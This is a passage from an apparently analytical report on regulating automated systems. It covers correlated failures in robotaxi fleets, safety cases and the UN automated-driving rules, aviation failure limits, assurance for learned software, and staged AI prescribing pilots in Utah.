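Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones also came in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five incidents in Phoenix on 19 April and seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. Potter reports that three more cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, six days before California's freeway ban. Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may well read the cones correctly.

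### The stoppage in Wuhan

A shared failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan halted a driverless taxi service for about four months. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars operated by Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic and would not move.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and several cars were hit from behind. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

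Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. It reopened in some suburban districts in August without publishing the exact cause of the failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). San Vicente writes in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) that China also suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months. This was a strong reaction to an evening without reported injuries, which supports the idea that people judge simultaneous failures more harshly than scattered ones.

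When one car loses its connection, stopping is often sensible, but a hundred cars stopping on the main roads can block a city. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, finished in June, would require automated cars to handle failures of communications or remote assistance with their own software.

### One algorithm in many hospitals

In medicine, a shared fault can cause steady harm without any dramatic event. Many American hospitals and insurers used the same commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as more frequent contact with nurses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that the algorithm ranked patients by the likely cost of their care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. In the hospital data the researchers studied, removing this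 disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A doctor who underestimates how ill some patients are harms only that doctor's patients, who can seek a second opinion. If two hospitals use the same algorithm, a patient who moves from one to the other could be subject to the same error at both.

### Risk that moves from one group to another

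The hospital algorithm also shows that an error shared by every copy can mainly harm one group of people. The same could happen with cars, even if total injuries fall.

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its cars could have that low a crash rate and still endanger children near school buses. But the public evidence doesn't show whether they put children at bus stops in more danger than other cars did. The recall report lists no collisions, and human drivers pass school buses illegally too. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do so before it decided on the recall, but the report includes no rates. There is even less evidence about wheelchair users, because Waymo's crash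 comparisons don't separate them from other pedestrians.

Suppose that human drivers in some country injure 1,000 pedestrians a year, and that two automated systems could replace them:

| Pedestrians injured per year | Human drivers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 60 | 285 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |

System A prevents the most injuries but doubles the risk to wheelchair users, perhaps because it often fails to recognise a wheelchair. On the most natural reading of Britain's draft principle against a disproportionate rise in risk for any group, A would fail and B would pass, although B injures 200 more people a year. Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries would choose A, but wheelchair users could reasonably object that they never agreed to this trade-off and that other pedestrians get all the benefit.

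A regulator could avoid much of this dilemma by requiring a repair before approving A, since the car could get better at recognising wheelchairs without becoming less safe for other pedestrians. But if the repair took a year, the delay would allow 900 injuries that A would have prevented.

A regulator applying such a rule would have to name the groups in advance, estimate each group's risk from human drivers, and decide how large an increase counts as disproportionate. The last step is like choosing a non-inferiority margin in a medical trial, except that each group gets its own comparison.

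Crash records alone would rarely be enough to enforce the rule. In a trial a tenth the size of the national fleet, we would expect system A to injure four wheelchair users where human drivers would injure two. Even if system A posed the same risk as human drivers, four or more injuries would occur about 14 per cent of the time. The regulator would need to test the system directly, with dummies in wheelchairs on a track and many kinds of wheelchair in simulation, and then check the crash record as it grows.

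### Replies to the objection

A company can repair every copy of a system at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but didn't stop. That same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 affected vehicles could drive, while it worked on a permanent fix.

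This is an advantage, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault and correcting it properly. Waymo's first updates did not keep all its cars out of construction zones, and NHTSA is investigating whether the school-bus update worked. The school-bus fault also began with an update, so updates can introduce faults across a fleet as well as fix them.

Human errors are also correlated, but usually much more weakly than those of identical copies. Drivers are more likely to be drunk on a Saturday night, everyone is tired in the small hours, and doctors who trained under the same mistaken guideline may all mistreat the same disease. Suppose that one day in a hundred is 50 times as dangerous as the others for the 10,000 human operators, with the long-run average still at 0.1 failures a day. The variance in daily failures would only double, to about 0.2, compared with 1,000 for the shared fault.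 Some of the risks that people share are also predictable, so police and hospitals can schedule extra staff for Saturday nights.

Using several suppliers limits the size of a shared failure. If four companies each run 2,500 of the machines and their faults are independent, the average stays at 0.1 and the variance falls from 1,000 to 250. Shared failures then happen four times as often, but each stops only a quarter of the machines. The benefit shrinks if the companies depend on the same mobile network, map or cloud provider. In medicine, for example, products from different manufacturers may contain the same rented language model.

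### Duties for a whole fleet

These replies weaken the case for refusing approval, but they leave a strong case for duties that no individual driver has.

Fleet size is the most obvious thing to regulate. Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size (Reuters, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025). Rules California adopted in April 2026 let its Department of Motor Vehicles limit a company's fleet when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

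A regulator could base the limit on how long it would take to clear the streets. If a company can retrieve 30 cars an hour, and the fire service can accept blocked streets for two hours, then no more than 60 cars should be able to get stuck for the same reason. If the company can show that 90 per cent of stopped cars would restart by themselves, it could run 600. This rule would give the company a reason to make its cars less dependent on remote staff.

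Staged updates, in which a company installs new software on a few cars before the rest, limit how many cars a new fault can affect, but they are less reliable for finding the fault. Waymo received its 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one every four days across some 3,000 cars. If only 1 per cent of the fleet had been running the faulty release, the first citation would have taken more than a year, on average. Companies therefore also need to rerun tests of known dangers, such as stopped school buses, before each release.

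Regulators should also test what happens when many copies have a problem at the same time. They could cut the data connection to a large simulated fleet, turn off every traffic light in a district, or send the remote staff ten times the usual number of requests. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with city agencies, on the road if necessary. These rehearsals should cover more than power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display, and some had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

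California now requires companies to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. A regulator could check whether companies meet both limits by running an exercise in which hundreds of cars need attention at once.

The state will also collect data on immobilised vehicles, which could show whether a company has enough staff for its fleet. Cities need some of this information too. SFCTA reported that, at a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet or how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, the city can't estimate how many cars Waymo could keep moving in the next power cut.

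## Safety cases, risk limits and design assurance

A regulator can also approve a system because its engineering is sound and its risks are low, without asking how closely it matches a person. Road regulators mostly rely on safety cases for this. Aviation regulators combine numerical limits on failures with detailed rules for developing software. Human performance still plays a part in most of these methods, usually in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

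### A safety case for one claim

A safety case starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car yields to pedestrians at night on unlit streets with a 30 mph limit, and support this with the sub-claims below. A reviewer would look for rebuttals.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
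| The car detects a pedestrian at least 25 m ahead | Track tests with dummies in dark clothing | All the dummies were adult-sized |
| It predicts when the person will cross | Recorded night drives | Few recordings show people pushing bicycles |
| It can stop within 25 m | Brake tests | Engineers ran the tests on dry roads |
| It slows down if a sensor is dirty | Tests with covered sensors | Mist may blur the image too gradually to trigger the check |
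| Cars in service run the software that engineers tested | Release records | An urgent update may skip some tests |

The reviewer can check the objection about dry roads with arithmetic. At 30 mph the car travels 13.4 metres per second. If the software takes half a second to respond and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², it stops in 0.5 × 13.4 + 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7), or 19.5 m. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², it needs about 29 m and hits a pedestrian detected 25 m away. The manufacturer then has to improve the sensors, stop claiming that the car is safe in wet weather, or limit its speed on wet, unlit streets to 27 mph, from which it would stop in 24 m.

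The argument works without an estimate of how soon a person would have seen the pedestrian, and it covers combinations of speed and road surface that no examiner tried. But no car yields every time, so the manufacturer still has to state how often it may fail, and the table doesn't help set that limit.

A safety case can also be much weaker than its parts. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of five independent sub-claims, and the main claim depends on all of them, the reviewer should be only 77 per cent sure of the main claim. With 50 sub-claims, the figure falls to 8 per cent.

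### Cases written to persuade

The manufacturer writes the safety case and wants approval, so it has a reason to choose favorable evidence and stop looking for counterarguments. People can also convince themselves that a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the danger. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the case as paperwork.

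Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that safety cases for automated cars could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. It said the agency should either evaluate them itself or require outside experts to do so. The risk is greater in the United States because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

Independent review helps only if the reviewers are good at finding flaws. If a safety case contains five serious flaws and reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of finding each, they will find all five only about 8 per cent of the time. A regulator could measure reviewers' ability to find flaws by planting known errors in a practice case and counting how many they catch. It could also repeat a few of the manufacturer's tests, chosen without warning, and require the manufacturer to list every rebuttal it considered and explain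 why it rejected each.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, describes the draft as emphasizing the safety case rather than a single performance metric. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

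Manufacturers have to provide several kinds of evidence:

1. a safety management system, meaning the processes by which the company finds and controls risks throughout the product's life, which auditors inspect;
2. a safety case for the automated driving system;
3. results from simulation, test tracks and real roads;
4. reports on how the vehicles perform after approval.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that vehicles must carry a safety data recorder and that simulations must meet strict credibility criteria. A June amendment proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document what each simulation covers and its limitations.

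The audit of the safety management system examines the company rather than the car. Suppose a safety driver reports that a car nearly hit a scooter. The system should specify who records the report, who can halt the fleet and who checks the repair. Crashes are far too rare to reveal problems in this process quickly, but an auditor can find them by picking old reports and following each one through the company. If the company mishandles one report in five, an auditor who follows ten has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

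The two sets of rules have different legal effects, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan, and will bind those that apply it. Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to put it into national law. A country that concludes it can't must give the forum written reasons, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

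Countries in the 1958 agreement have six months from the United Nations notice of 30 July to object to Regulation 185, which will fail if more than one-fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

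Delegates have already found gaps. A British list in the papers from their October meetings, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes requirements on manufacturers that assessors have no instructions for checking, and assessments that match no requirement.

Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Their inner workings are hard to inspect, so investigators may struggle to find out why one crashed. They also make a safety case harder to write. The case for yielding at night had separate sub-claims for detecting a pedestrian and predicting that the person would cross, and engineers could test each part of a conventional system against its own sub-claim. An end-to-end model may have no separate part that detects pedestrians. If the car brakes late, engineers can measure the delay but may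 not know whether the model failed to detect the person or predicted that the person would wait.

### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

The draft UN rules still use a human comparator. Their central principle, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), requires a system to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

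The ban on unreasonable risk covers hazards that have no human counterpart. If a lost data connection makes every car in a district stop, comparing the cars with a careful driver helps little, because drivers don't need a data connection. A regulator can still call the risk unreasonable. It can also call the risk from an easily repaired fault unreasonable, even in a car that crashes less often than human drivers do. Waymo recalled its cars for passing school buses while reporting far fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers cause.

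A ban on "unreasonable" risk doesn't specify how many injuries are too many. For ordinary driving, the most obvious reference is the number that careful drivers cause. Probably, then, the comparison with careful drivers mainly determines how well the car must drive, while the ban mainly covers technical failures and avoidable faults.

Neither requirement gives an assessor something to measure. Consumer Reports calls the comparison with a hypothetical driver "by itself insufficient" unless NHTSA also has objective criteria for judging it. It also points out that "unreasonable risk" is already the standard in American vehicle safety law, where NHTSA mostly applies it when investigating defects in vehicles on the road. Those investigators have a particular fault and some incidents to examine, but an assessor applying the standard before approval may have neither.

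### American federal policy

The United States voted for the UN rules, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), but American vehicle law makes them awkward to adopt. Federal safety standards must be objective, whereas a safety case requires an assessor to judge whether an argument is convincing.

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to turn into one or more federal standards. It plans to identify behavioural competencies and find objective, repeatable tests for each. This approach resembles the driving tests that British officials and researchers in Michigan have developed, but without an examiner's opinion. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium of the engineering society SAE will support the work. *The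 Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in September NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice, which comes before a formal proposal. A binding standard is therefore probably years away.

NHTSA is also replacing its 2017 voluntary guidance for developers. It will publish the new guidance chapter by chapter, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Possible chapters cover safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

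If these plans go ahead, the United States will have binding tests and voluntary safety cases, whereas the UN rules make the safety case compulsory and rely less on tests with pass marks. A company can't pass an objective test by argument, but the test covers only the situations written into it. A safety case can cover many more, though a skilled writer can hide its weak points. Consumer Reports wants both, and says that submitting a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from meeting safety standards. In its 2024 survey, 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported, and another 20 per cent somewhat supported, a "vision test" showing that automated cars detect and respond to others on the road as well as a human driver would.

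Until the standards change, a manufacturer that wants to sell cars without steering wheels or pedals usually needs an exemption. One legal ground is that the vehicle's overall safety is at least equal to that of vehicles that meet all the standards. Nearly all of those vehicles have human drivers, so if "overall safety" includes how the software drives, the exemption reintroduces a comparison with people. Fischer reports that NHTSA granted the first exemption for commercial robotaxis without these controls earlier in 2026. The agency found that a single set of terms for a vehicle's whole life was often impractical, so it can now attach operating terms and change them as a system develops.

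The US Department of Transportation promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in its national strategy of 3 September, but the strategy creates no new obligations (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). NHTSA has formally withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for companies that make or operate automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Congress has been considering a federal framework. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* lists safety expectations and the power of federal law to override state rules among the unsettled questions.

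### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators do put a number on acceptable risk. For large aircraft, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The usual derivation runs as follows:

1. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, from all causes.
2. The aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse.
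3. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic.
4. They divided the allowance equally among those failures.

In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit was derived from the accident record of aircraft that people designed, maintained and flew, so it is not purely an engineering result. If those aircraft had had half the accident rate, the same reasoning would have produced a limit half as high.

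The derivation also raises a problem for any machine that replaces the pilot. The limit covers only the tenth of accidents that the aircraft's systems caused, and many of the others involved mistakes by the crew. Suppose pilots' mistakes caused six in every ten serious accidents, or six per 10 million hours. Software that flew exactly as well as those pilots would then cause six times as many accidents as the allowance for all the aircraft's systems combined. If a regulator treated the software's mistakes as a single type of failure, their rate would be 600 times the limit for one type of failure. The regulator must decide whether to hold the software to the pilots' record or to the much stricter limit for equipment.

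How engineers classify a failure can also depend on how they expect pilots to respond. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system that could push the aircraft's nose down, and its safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a malfunction. Boeing therefore did not classify a malfunction as catastrophic, so the limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, did not apply. In 2018 and 2019 two crews failed to regain control after the system malfunctioned, and 346 people died. The limit was strict enough, but the engineers had misjudged how competent pilots would respond.

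### The European figure for cars

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) require manufacturers to document that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" during its lifetime. They also give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Like the limit for aircraft, this figure comes from the accident record of human-operated vehicles.

The aviation limit of one in a billion hours applies to each type of failure, while the European figure of one in 10 million covers the whole driving system. Adding up the limits for aviation's 100 types of failure also gives one in 10 million hours, so the hundredfold gap does not show that the European figure is more lenient. The two totals still measure different things, since a single catastrophic failure in an airliner may kill hundreds of people.

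At an average of 30 mph, the European figure means one death per 300 million miles. The American rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 83 million, so a car that met the European figure at that speed would be three to four times as safe. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for 3,000 hours a year, could still kill 30 people a year and meet the figure.

### Probabilities too small to observe

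Nobody can confirm such limits by waiting for failures. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to reach that total. Confirming the European figure would take 30 million hours without a death. At 30 mph, that is 900 million miles, more than three times Waymo's record up to June 2026.

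Engineers reply that they can measure how often each component fails and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose an aircraft has three computers, any one of which can fly it, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. A few thousand hours of testing can establish that rate. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

The weak point is the assumption that the computers fail independently. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects all three computers, such as the same software error, they will all fail together about once in a million hours. That is 1,000 times the limit, and tests on single computers would probably not have revealed the shared cause. A calculated probability is therefore reliable only if engineers have searched thoroughly for shared causes.

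Regulators can also watch for more common events that come before crashes. A European Commission paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises tested several such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a set of American recordings of volunteers' driving. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent.

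However, those were human drivers, for whom a short gap is dangerous partly because they react slowly and look away. A computer that reacts faster might follow just as closely with less risk, and its crashes might begin with an error that doesn't show up in the gap, such as misreading a row of cones. Before a regulator relied on these indicators, researchers would have to check them again on automated cars.

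### Assurance for software that learns from data

Software doesn't wear out, and it makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a pump does. Aviation regulators therefore require design assurance rather than a probability of programming error. Design assurance is a disciplined way of developing and checking software that becomes stricter as the consequences of an error become worse.

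At the strictest level, engineers trace every requirement to the code and all the code back to a requirement. They also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an aircraft should sound a warning when it is flying low with its wheels up. In three tests, the warning sounds when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, and stays silent when it is high with its wheels up and when it is low with its wheels down. These tests show that changing either the height or the wheel position alone can change whether the warning sounds.

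Engineers learn little from the method about a neural network that finds runways in camera images. The network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a single image can exercise nearly all of it. The network stores what it has learned in millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a wet runway at dusk".

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has developed an approach called learning assurance, which extends the discipline to data and training. It formed part of the AI rules that the agency proposed in November 2025. In outline, engineers:

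1. define the conditions in which the network has to work;
2. show that the training data represent those conditions and carry correct labels;
3. record how they trained the network, so that others can examine the process;
4. test it on separate data and check that small changes to an image don't cause large changes in the answer;
5. confirm that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they tested.

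Checking the data can expose a weakness before anyone trains the network. Four kinds of light, five of weather, six runway surfaces and five angles of approach make 600 combinations. A collection of 100,000 images could easily include no snowy concrete runway at dusk. But the check works only for conditions someone has listed. If nobody listed closed runways, which carry a large painted cross, the data could look complete without them.

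American regulators have moved in a similar direction but in less detail. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes software that stops learning before it enters service from software that continues to learn. The first kind is much easier to assure because the version in the air is the one engineers tested, but they can't yet show its reliability as confidently as they can for conventional software.

### Good processes and bad results

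Critics of process evidence can point out that a careful company may still produce a dangerous system. The retraining experiment that Kim cites suggests that two teams could follow identical procedures and produce networks that behave differently, even though an auditor would find both teams' records acceptable.

This is a good reason not to approve a system on process evidence alone, but combining it with behavioural tests gives stronger evidence than using either by itself. Behavioural tests show only what one version did in the situations that testers tried. An audit can establish whether the company reruns its school-bus tests before each update, which provides some evidence about future versions.

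A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would give process evidence more weight. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would require carmakers to have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes, which would avoid the need for special tests for AI products and for a new approval each time a model is updated. This would be faster than reapproving every small update, but a retrained model would still need retesting, because good records can't show whether it still brakes for pedestrians.

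### Monitors that hand control to simpler software

Engineers can also use a run-time monitor to limit the damage a learned system can do. The monitor is a separate program that checks the system while it operates. If the system is about to do something unsafe, the monitor gives control to a simpler program that engineers have verified by conventional methods.

Suppose a learned system flies a delivery drone at 20 m/s near a stadium it must not enter. The backup needs half a second to take over and can then slow the drone at 4 m/s², so the drone needs 0.5 × 20 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 60 m to stop. The monitor therefore hands control to the backup if the drone is still approaching when it is 60 m from the boundary. This rule doesn't depend on why the learned system is heading for the stadium, and engineers can check the short calculation far more thoroughly than a neural network.

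A monitor also makes very small probabilities easier to support with evidence. If the learned system does something unsafe once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one unsafe action in 10,000, an unsafe action gets through once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 300 million hours without a failure. Supporting the two figures separately would take 30,000 hours of operation without an unsafe action and 30,000 simulated unsafe actions, all of which the monitor catches.

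The calculation also assumes that the drone and its monitor fail independently. Suppose they use the same satellite receiver, and 1 per cent of the unsafe actions happen because the receiver reports the wrong position. The monitor will miss all of those, so an unsafe action gets through about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as calculated. A separate receiver might not help if something blocks both signals.

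Monitors work best when the danger has a simple definition, such as crossing a boundary or flying too low. They are less useful for deciding whether a dark shape is a pedestrian or a shadow. A monitor that did this reliably would have to recognise pedestrians itself, probably with its own learned software. A simpler monitor could use radar to stop the car for any large object ahead, but it might brake for a plastic sheet on a motorway.

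The backup also needs something safe to do. A drone can often hover or land in a field, but an airliner has to keep flying, and a car that stops may block an ambulance. The stoppage in Wuhan and the Cruise dragging both happened while cars were performing manoeuvres meant to keep people safe. Engineers can verify that a backup program stops the car as specified, but they also have to show that stopping is the right thing to do in that situation.

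## Provisional approval and monitoring in service

Some evidence about a system can be gathered only once it is in use. A regulator can therefore use the supervised stages of a human licence without the examination. It permits a narrow use, monitors the results, and then widens or withdraws the permission. The machine's record in the job replaces a score on a test designed for people. However, the first patients or road users are exposed to the machine before it has any such record.

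### Evidence-based licensure

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that advises the US Department of Defense, worked out an early version of this approach. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, were mainly concerned with military systems that keep learning after delivery. Testers can never finish testing such a system, because it may respond differently to the same situation next month. The proposal goes roughly as follows:

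1. State what the system must do and in which conditions, for example that a drone will not fly into obstacles.
2. For each requirement, build a "normative oracle", a way of scoring the system's behaviour against an independent standard.
3. Collect evidence from the start of development, including mathematical proofs, simulations and physical tests.
4. License the system only for the missions and conditions in which the evidence is strong enough.
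5. Use data from service to support a wider licence.
6. Test the system again after it changes, and recall a unit if its decisions drift away from the standard.

An oracle can be much simpler than the system it checks. Choosing a good path through rough ground is difficult, but anyone can tell when a vehicle is stuck.

Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that has trouble in high winds, especially near trees and buildings. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences would allow either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and only the last would cover general use. The steps are separate because a drone that can handle gusts over a field, and trees in calm air, may still hit a tree in a gust.

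In a later summary, *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) adds that testers should record why a system fails. A drone that hits a tree may not have detected it, may not have recognised it, or may have steered into it to avoid something worse. If testers can show that the drone avoids trees for the right reasons, they have grounds to trust it near trees that were not in the tests. This would answer part of the objection to examinations, but engineers must be able to inspect the system's reasoning, which is difficult with a single large neural network.

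The framework was a research proposal, and Tate and colleagues acknowledged that existing methods were not good enough to field systems that learn. In 2019 Tate still described combining the separate stages of military testing as a major cultural and organisational challenge. In 2020 Costello, the naval officer who studied autonomous helicopters, reported that the Navy had no approved way to certify autonomy. Some civilian regulators now grant narrow permissions and widen them as evidence accumulates, though usually without formal oracles.

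### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office signed such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The service opened in January 2026.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug.

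The signed terms, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), set out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

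The agreement listed performance measures, such as how often physicians agreed with the software, but set no scores that the software had to reach. The list of permitted medicines had more than 175 entries, so 250 patients meant fewer than two per medicine on average. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened this rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the Office must approve the move to the second phase.

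ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports the first published results. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It passed the other 28 per cent to a physician, who thought this appropriate in 69 per cent of them. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

| Software's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
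|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Too cautious | 87 |

The 65 renewals matter most because the software would have sent them straight to the pharmacy in the later phases. They weren't necessarily dangerous, since a physician who asks for a blood test may renew the prescription once the result arrives. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

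Still, 91 per cent would fail the standard Utah set for another company, Legion Health. Its renewal software needs more than 98 per cent agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The 91 per cent is also well below the 99.2 per cent in an earlier study that Doctronic cited in its application, which compared its AI's treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to observe a system in the actual job before relying on its developer's figures.

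### Who can stop the pilot

The state's medical board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service had opened. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and that patients who renew without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

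The directors of the Office and of the state's licensing division refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer about the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would follow. The board is advisory, so it could not overrule the directors. It has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

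The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. If a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure occurs in one of its newer pilots, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians automatically go back to reviewing every case.

Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania physician who had earlier argued with colleagues for licensing clinical AI, criticises the whole arrangement in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He writes that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and "deploy first while promising to study performance later". He wants national standards and, before any patient is involved, tests for known weaknesses such as made-up facts and excessive agreement with the patient.

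The Office replies that it and the licensing division must approve any benchmark a company proposes. It also plans to have third parties evaluate new proposals. This partly answers the criticism, but when an approved benchmark has no numerical threshold, as in Doctronic's case, the regulator has to decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

### What 100 patients can show

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began prescribing acne creams in Utah to people who had no existing prescription. Patients upload photographs of their faces, and the AI judges how severe the acne is and chooses from a short list of treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah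 pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said instead that the second stage covers about 500 further patients.

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate is at most about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent, which would still allow up to about 120 errors if the service then treated 20,000 people.

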